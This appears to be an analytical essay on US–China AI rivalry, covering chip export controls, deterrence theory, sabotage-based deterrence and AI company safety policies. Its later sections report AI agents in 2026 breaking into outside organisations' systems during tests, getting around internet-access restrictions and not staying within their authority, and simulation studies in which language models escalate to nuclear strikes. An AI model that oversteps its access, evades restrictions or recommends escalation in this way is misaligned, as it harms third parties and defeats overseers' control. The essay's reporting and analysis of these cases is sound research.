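Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's declared purpose of stopping foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". But the limit on data centres depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what the customer does with the chips. The same computing threshold applies to a Chinese company that trains a model to design medicines and to one that works for the army. American officials may think they can't tell the two apart from outside. If so, a rule covering only military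 users would not protect the United States, and this rule's breadth doesn't show that the officials want to hold back the Chinese economy.

### A rule made for Washington

Domestic politics may explain the timing better than anything China had just done. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), he had come under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. VOA cites a New York Times report that US authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited the executive. Beijing denies that she was a spy.

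*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the chip rule to the Nvidia controversy. Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that domestic pressure and power struggles between departments were driving America's containment policy.

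The spiral and deterrence models both treat a government's policy as a response to its rival, so neither accounts well for policy driven by domestic politics. Officials who tighten controls to satisfy Congress may give little thought to how Beijing will react. The controls still affect China, and Beijing can't easily tell whether a rule is meant to satisfy Congress or to weaken China.

Bessent's roles made the signal harder to read. The Taiwanese newspaper udn reports that he led the American side in the AI talks with China, and according to a Politico report cited by Global Times, he also pushed through the chip rule. A Chinese official who already thought American proposals were traps could see this as confirmation. But Bessent may have both worried about an AI accident and wanted China to have fewer chips.

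China's commerce ministry spokesperson promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But Xi welcomed Trump warmly to Shenzhen that week. On 24 November, the ministry extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

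Washington got tougher and Beijing held back, which appears to support the deterrence model, but China had other reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that officials in Beijing see Trump as their best hope of stopping further controls, and that new mineral restrictions would wreck the trade truce. The ministry also kept the threat in place by extending the suspension for only two months, after a first suspension of a year.

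Suppose an American analyst thinks China is equally likely to want mainly security or supremacy. She puts the chance of China extending the suspension at 80% if it wants security and 70% if it wants supremacy, because even then it would need American chips and customers while it caught up. The extension should then raise her estimate that China wants security from 50% to only about 53%. Most of what the two governments did that autumn is similarly weak evidence, because a state seeking either security or supremacy had good reason to do it.

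Beijing's next decision, whether to extend the suspension, could be more informative. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies have until mid-February, 90 days in all, to obtain licences, and the suspension expires before then. If China lets it lapse while Washington is granting most licences, fear of the new rule will be a poor explanation for that decision. If Washington refuses most licences and China retaliates, both models will again fit China's behaviour.

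### How far the mirror image goes

The mirror image that Bronfenbrenner saw between Americans and Soviets in 1961 also runs through the record on AI:

| | Washington on Beijing | Beijing on Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Why the other side wants limits | "They want to stop our progress" (Trump, probably about China) | To set a trap (Sullivan's account of the Chinese view) |
| The other side's stated aims | China's focus on applications may be "a fake out" | Washington has "overstretched the concept of national security" |
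| Past agreements | Some left American companies worse off | The new chip rule violates "common understandings" |
| One's own controls | They protect national security | They are "precise and limited" |

The comparison has limits. The remark about a trap is an American's account of what Chinese officials think, and Americans could be wrong about that, as Democrats and Republicans often were about each other. Chinese officials themselves talk mostly about chips. Beijing's main accusation, that Washington is trying to slow Chinese AI, is also better supported than Trump's. Washington's controls do slow Chinese AI, so only the motive is in dispute. China's controls on minerals could hurt American chipmakers, but Xi's calls for human control of AI don't show that he wants to stop American progress.

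American suspicions about military use also have some basis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In November 2026 reports claimed that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, had bought several H200 chips despite the controls. Mao Ning neither confirmed nor denied the purchase, saying "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

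Military interest in AI doesn't show that a country plans to attack anyone. Hegseth has also ordered the American armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and Chinese planners can draw the same conclusions from his order that Americans draw from the Chinese army's plans.

Unlike the foreign ministry, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University blames neither government in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao argues that talk of a race encourages officials in both countries to treat "even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive or strategic moves", and that even sincere proposals for cooperation then look like attempts to gain an advantage. This argument is close to the spiral model. It describes the Geneva talks well but is less convincing about the chip controls. American officials have openly said they want a large lead, so Chinese officials didn't need to be misled by talk of a race to conclude that the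 controls were meant to preserve that lead.

People who expect hostility can also discount friendly behaviour. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called Trump and Xi's Shenzhen meeting their "friendliest, most positive" of the year, but told NDTV that it would not alter "the fundamental choices the US has made" to compete with China. He had some reason to think so, since the new chip rule took effect on the day the two presidents met.

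## Does AI make misperception between military powers more dangerous?

Civilian and military AI run on the same chips, so military planners struggle to tell what a rival's data centres are for. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive uses of AI often look alike, and nobody yet knows which has the advantage.

### Data centres say little about intentions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which also have civilian and military uses. A country's intentions are harder to infer from its AI development than from its work on these technologies, because AI is useful in almost every industry. A country that wanted AI mainly for hospitals and factories would buy many of the same chips as one that wanted it for war.

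Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China wants military dominance. She thinks China is 95% likely to build huge data centres if it wants dominance, and 90% likely if it only wants growth and safety. News that China is building them should raise her estimate to just 21%. If she forgets the commercial reasons for building them and thinks a peaceful China would be only 30% likely to do so, the same news raises her estimate to 44%.

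AI also makes it harder for a peaceful state to reassure its rivals, because the state can't simply choose weapons that threaten nobody. If it held back on AI to calm its rivals, it might have to give up much of the economic growth it hoped for.

### Nobody can count it

Satellite photographs helped end the missile gap scare because they showed how many launchers the Soviet Union had. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI this way, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether the company inside has found a way to get twice as much out of its chips.

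Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained in a 1995 article why this kind of disagreement can cause a war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and would each lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 35 to each, and both would prefer to split the prize evenly. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, war seems worth 55 to each, and no division of the prize can give them both that much.

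Uncertainty can also make both sides cautious. If each thought it had only a 30% chance of winning, they would find it easier to settle. But secret cyberattacks encourage optimism, because a state that has broken into its rival's military networks knows about its advantage while the rival doesn't.

### Would attack or defence gain more?

An AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker exploit them or a defender fix them. The most serious worry is about nuclear deterrence, which works as long as a country that strikes first can expect devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or find all of a rival's mobile missile launchers. Russian and Chinese planners already distrust missile defences, and AI might make these good enough to stop retaliation.

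According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence, arguing that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The arithmetic of a first strike supports this view. Even if an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. An attack on the command system could disable many launchers at once, but Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt with a cyberattack.

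A government might panic even if Fearon is right. European leaders before 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking first and planned for an early attack. A leader who believed that AI was about to expose her country's submarines would have a reason to use her missiles early in a crisis, even if she was wrong.

### Acting before it is too late

The prospect of a rival gaining a sudden lead also tempts a state to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. If so, a state about to fall behind might never catch up, and would have to act while it still could. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

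In both cases the United States held back and the rival got its weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to expect similar restraint over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless. The risk would be greater if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at high speed. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a change it feared.

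### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, Schmidt and Wang, think states could use this fear to keep the peace. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Schmidt and Wang had both previously urged Washington to compete harder on AI.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the state to lose control of its AI or to use it to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in roughly this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To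 keep the situation stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, sabotage would deter racing only if states could identify who was racing. A player who races alone gets 4, and players who both hold back get 3. Suppose sabotage takes 3 points from its victim, and that rivals sabotage 80% of racing projects and, by mistake, 10% of innocent ones. If the other player holds back, racing yields 1.6 on average and holding back yields 2.7, so holding back is the better choice. If rivals mistakenly sabotage half of all innocent projects, holding back yields only 1.5, and racing is again the better choice. Ordinary commercial projects and bids for dominance use similar data centres, so such mistakes could be common.

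In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but they worry that better surveillance and security could make secret sabotage impossible. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack on the data centres, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a rival's dominance would be a loss of 100. Secret sabotage has a 20% chance of preventing it and carries an expected loss of 2, so a government should try it once it thinks the chance that the rival will reach dominance is above 10%. Bombing has a 50% chance of working, but its expected loss, including the risk of a wider war, is 30, so it makes sense only once the government thinks the chance of dominance is above 60%. Without the secret option, the government would do nothing while its estimate rose from 10% to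 60%, and its first move would be an act of war. The rival might also not believe the threat of bombing until it was carried out.

Preparing for sabotage could look like aggression. To disrupt a training run quickly, a state would probably need to break into its rival's systems beforehand. If the rival found the intruders, it would have trouble telling whether they were there to deter a race or to help the other state win it.

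### Less time to check

Automation could leave officials less time to find out that they have misread a rival. Suppose that on any day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rival is launching an attack. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1% of days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%. If the alarm passes a check that rules out 90% of false alarms and never rejects a real one, the chance rises to about 50%. If it passes a second, independent check of the same kind, the chance rises to about 91%. Officials who don't have time for either check must respond to an alarm that is probably false.

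*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", built to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, is a precedent for automating part of the decision. Even a human who makes the final choice may have only a few minutes and an assessment written by AI. If the AI has misread the rival's intentions, leaving the final choice to a human won't help much.

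Conventional forces face stronger pressure to automate. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. They expect a race to push commanders to hand more decisions to AI, because it reacts faster than people do.

According to Arbel and Tokson, US defence secretary Hegseth said that military AI "is going to be a race" and "therefore speed wins", and he ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment". He was talking about how fast to adopt AI, not how fast to decide in a crisis. A military could adopt AI quickly and still require a long human review before it fires. But adopting AI in a hurry leaves less time to discover how a system misreads an opponent, and officers who have learned that speed wins may not want the review.

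### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play or advise the leaders of rival countries. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight invented countries interacting for 14 turns, with one model controlling all of them. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade deals to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation 10 times for each of five models in each of three scenarios, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

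None of the models de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. All these models are now obsolete, and some of the simulated countries had conflicting goals from the start.

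Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed simulation with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match that intention. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

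At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175, a nuclear show of force, to 900, above the level of a threat to launch a strategic nuclear strike. Payne gave deadlines only in certain scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change. Still, the result suggests that a model that seems safe in a slow test could behave very differently when time is short.

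The simulation also included accidents, which happened in 86% of games. An accident made a model's action more aggressive than the one it had chosen, and only that model was told that it was an accident. In two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser strike or threat, and an accident escalated it.

The models' worst misreadings often came from expecting too much restraint. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, the same kind of doubt that aggressors have in the deterrence model. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in a crisis over an alliance, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. A game between two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, reached nuclear use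 by turn 4.

The rules of Payne's games rewarded aggression, which makes the results look more alarming than they are. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game, so a model trying to win had little reason to make concessions. The games therefore can't show what the same models would advise a president who mainly wanted to avoid a war.

Jensen and colleagues come closer to that question. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of a few options. By changing the country and the wording and asking each version five times, they collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, less than 2% of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, while 8% to 22% recommended nuclear threats.

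Even a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision could add up in a long crisis. The two sides in Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently carried that 2% chance, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rules and the way each side responded to the other probably contributed a lot to the much higher figure in his games.

Asking the same question again could also change the advice. All five answers agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases, and in 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Three of the eight models became significantly more likely to recommend a nuclear threat or attack when the question included added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. The biggest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek. An official who describes a rival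 as a threat to the nation's existence may therefore get more aggressive advice from the same model.

The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a country that couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended one almost every time in all four languages tested, which did not include Chinese. Launching guaranteed victory and the instructions didn't mention civilians, so this game is also a poor guide to the advice models would give in a real crisis. But it suggests that two allies could ask the same model about the same crisis in different languages and get different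 answers.

### Do the models take sides?

Language models learn from human writing, so they may also learn to favour an in-group. Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that many models completed sentences beginning "We are" more positively than sentences beginning "They are". Jensen and colleagues cite a newer test based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

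In their own escalation scenarios, the researchers changed only the country that the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. France was close to Russia, and China was just below Britain, so the results didn't divide neatly between Western countries and the rest.

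Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The results also concern what models advise a country to do, so a different test is needed to learn whether models misread intentions in a partisan way. Researchers would need to describe the same military exercise twice, once as Chinese and once as French, and ask the models what it was for.

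### Could AI make judgement calmer?

AI might instead help governments understand each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that very capable AI could provide better information and help monitor arms control agreements. Such AI might also be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions. In the false-alarm example, a system that could run both checks in a minute would give officials a 91% reliable warning without taking any of their time.

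Double-checking an alarm works only if the checks are independent. If the same model raises the alarm and then checks it, or if both checks rely on data that an enemy has tampered with, the second answer may repeat the first one's mistake, and officials could become more confident in it.

In one of Payne's games, Claude, playing against Gemini, wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it chose to de-escalate. Jervis wanted leaders to make this kind of judgement. In another game, Claude also recognized a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply to avoid looking weak. People also escalate for this reason, but in the only comparison with human experts that Jensen and colleagues describe, a wargame about the United States and China without nuclear options, the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

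An AI adviser that favors restraint can also misjudge an aggressive rival. GPT-5.2's restraint kept the peace when it faced a copy of itself, but other models exploited it. A government would need an adviser that could tell restrained opponents from aggressive ones, a problem human analysts also face.

AI advisers have a practical advantage over human ones because they are easier to test. An intelligence agency can run a report through a model hundreds of times, with and without the countries' names switched, whereas a human analyst would remember the first reading. If the model classifies a missile deployment as defensive when the United States carries it out but aggressive when China does, the agency has found either a bias or a difference it should be able to explain.

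## Does rivalry make AI companies less careful?

A few companies decide how long to test a new AI model before anyone uses it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete for customers, staff and money, and the founders of several of them distrusted one another before the companies had products to sell.

### Better us than them

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's own posts. Google had bought DeepMind, the London AI company run by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015.

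Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", because he thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also reports that, according to OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, he worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In another 2016 email, which OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. The emails are good evidence of what Musk believed, but they don't show what Hassabis wanted.

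By 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had a similar fear about Musk, who wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive and a major shareholder. They warned him that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but the way he negotiated convinced them that he did. He later left OpenAI and in 2023 founded xAI.

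Anthropic also came out of a disagreement at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and started the company in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that people with a different vision should go and pursue it with others they trust. He hoped a careful company would set an example that its rivals would feel pressure to follow.

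Starting a more careful company can seem sensible to each founder and still leave everyone less safe. Suppose two companies can build powerful AI, and either would have a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it worked alone. Each thinks its own risk is 10% and the other's is 20%. If both compete, they hurry, which adds 4 percentage points to each one's risk, and each is equally likely to finish first. A company that stays out expects a 20% risk from its rival. If it competes, it expects a 19% risk, the average of 14% and 24%, so it competes to make the world safer. The other company reasons the same way, and the true risk rises from 15% to 19%.

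The argument is sound if one company really is much safer. If the true risks are 5% and 25%, and the careless company would otherwise work alone, the careful one reduces the risk from 25% to 19% by competing. But two rivals can't both be the safer one, and people tend to think better of their own side, as Brewer's East African groups did.

### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for "adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

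In the enmity model, a follower that kept this promise would let a careful leader take its time. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were careful enough to deserve help, and Musk's emails show how harshly a founder can judge a competitor. The promise also applied only if the other project was about to succeed before OpenAI did. OpenAI could reasonably say it wasn't behind in a close race, which is when stepping aside would do the most good.

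In a later post about its plans for AGI, OpenAI cited this clause and a cap on its investors' returns as protections against reckless competition. The company has since restructured as a for-profit without the cap. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also removed "safely" from its mission. According to Euronews (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside. The charter was still on its website in June, however.

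Altman argues against helping a single winner. He wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring". If OpenAI helped one project finish first, it might create the concentration of power its founders feared. Sharing the technology widely avoids this, but it leaves more companies in the race, each with a reason to hurry.

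### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, after previously allowing them months. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023.

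A few days later, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave a more benign reason for changing how it tests. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence", and its experts would still investigate some risks in depth.

Automation can make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that manual testers have a 2% chance of finding on any given day. They would find it 97% of the time in six months, but only 13% of the time in a week. If automated tests raised the daily chance to 20%, the chance of finding it within a week would rise to 79%, which is still lower than with six months of manual testing. Automated tests help least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

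If rivalry makes companies careless, we would expect shorter testing, but better tools and more frequent releases could also shorten it. Knowing how long testers spent on each model and when competitors released their own models would help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI cut its testing most sharply when a rival was about to overtake it, better tools would not explain the cuts well.

### If a rival is careless

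OpenAI's new safety policy requires safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. But OpenAI wrote that it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this line.

The full clause is narrower than that sentence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed such a system. It can then relax its safeguards only if it:

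- judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition makes sense for some dangers but not others. Suppose a careless rival's model gives terrorists a 5% chance of carrying out a disastrous attack. They need only one model, so a second one with equally weak safeguards adds little danger. But when an AI system could escape human control, each system adds a separate risk. Two systems with independent 5% risks have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster. OpenAI's framework covers both kinds of danger, so if the company applied this condition honestly, it could rarely relax its safeguards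 against losing control.

Two companies with this clause could also weaken their safeguards by mistake. Suppose both score 80 on some scale of protection, and each underestimates the other by 10%. The first believes the second is at 72, so it drops to 73. The second then believes the first is at about 66 and drops to 67, which lets the first drop to 61. At every step, each thinks it is the more careful one. The requirement to confirm what a rival has done should prevent this, but companies can't easily inspect each other's safeguards.

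### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise, one that didn't depend on what anyone else did. PC Gamer quotes the original version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's AI outgrew its safety procedures.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the promise. The new version (2026) blames a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommends strict precautions for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if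 competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. This could be prudent, since a promise that the company would break under pressure protects nobody. But competitors that read the policy learn that Anthropic may not stop either, which gives them another reason to keep going.

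Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay if necessary |
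| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the July version, these are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

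None of these commitments requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. In the enmity model, the leader has the least room for precautions in a close race, so an unconditional promise would matter most there. The second commitment is also hard to trigger if there are many competitors. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of four rivals was careful, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 66% sure that all four were.

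Anthropic softened this in April, in changes it described as mostly clarifications. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This doesn't restore the old promise, because the company could still decide against pausing.

The policy now requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and requires outside experts to review some of these reports. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a dangerous model than under the old policy, but Anthropic has more freedom to keep developing it.

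Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote policies that suit an assurance game, in which each company prefers to be careful as long as the others are too. But if every company waits for proof that the others are careful, they may all end up racing.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the pause to the break-in and to signs that a new model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking.

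The August pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. A few days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic also said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

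OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI still gave Astra as an example of a model it was holding back, and admitted that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

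Some of the new precautions also use resources for as long as they stay in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to all its work, OpenAI would get ten months' worth of work out of a year's computing, two months less than a rival with the same computing that skipped the monitoring.

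Calls for restraint that year included a staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei's 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

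Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns. His example is a fair challenge to the idea that no company can delay a model unless its rivals do too. But Meta chose how long to wait, and a company that decides for itself when a model is safe may decide sooner if it is losing customers.

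The companies' pledges on evaluators commit them to less than their agreement on pace suggests. Outside evaluators can reveal that a company is cutting corners, but they don't slow it down unless they can delay a release or their findings embarrass it. Only Amodei's second and third steps would directly affect the speed of the race, and no company can carry those out alone.

### OpenAI asks for common limits

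On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still praise competition for driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, but they also call for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as a series of steps that each require developers to put safeguards in place first.

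Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards, which would let companies be careful without falling behind. One reason it gave was that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The first limit it proposes would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model is doing. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using several tests along with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The idea builds on an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

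This is direct evidence that OpenAI thinks a company gives up more by being cautious when it has rivals. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have paused for longer without rivals, because a business that wants new rules has a reason to emphasize what it sacrificed. Competitors may also suspect that a company with one of the strongest models wants limits that would stop them from overtaking it. They could test this by checking whether the limits would restrict OpenAI's next model as much as their own.

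### Why did they hold back?

The pauses show that a company can stop despite competition, contrary to the strongest claim about rivalry. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow AI development alone without regulation. OpenAI did slow its own work, but only for weeks or months, and it then asked for common rules. Rivalry may limit how long a company can pause more than it affects whether the company pauses at all.

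The pauses don't show that the companies put safety ahead of profit. If a pause costs $1 billion in lost sales and another break-in would cost $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause saves money on average if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 5 percentage points. A company with no rivals and no interest in safety would make the same choice. It would be stronger evidence if a company paused before anything had gone wrong, just as a competitor was about to overtake it.

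Companies also adopt some safeguards because the law requires them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI kept its separate Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. A safeguard in the first document may be there because of European regulators, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if it faced pressure only from competitors.

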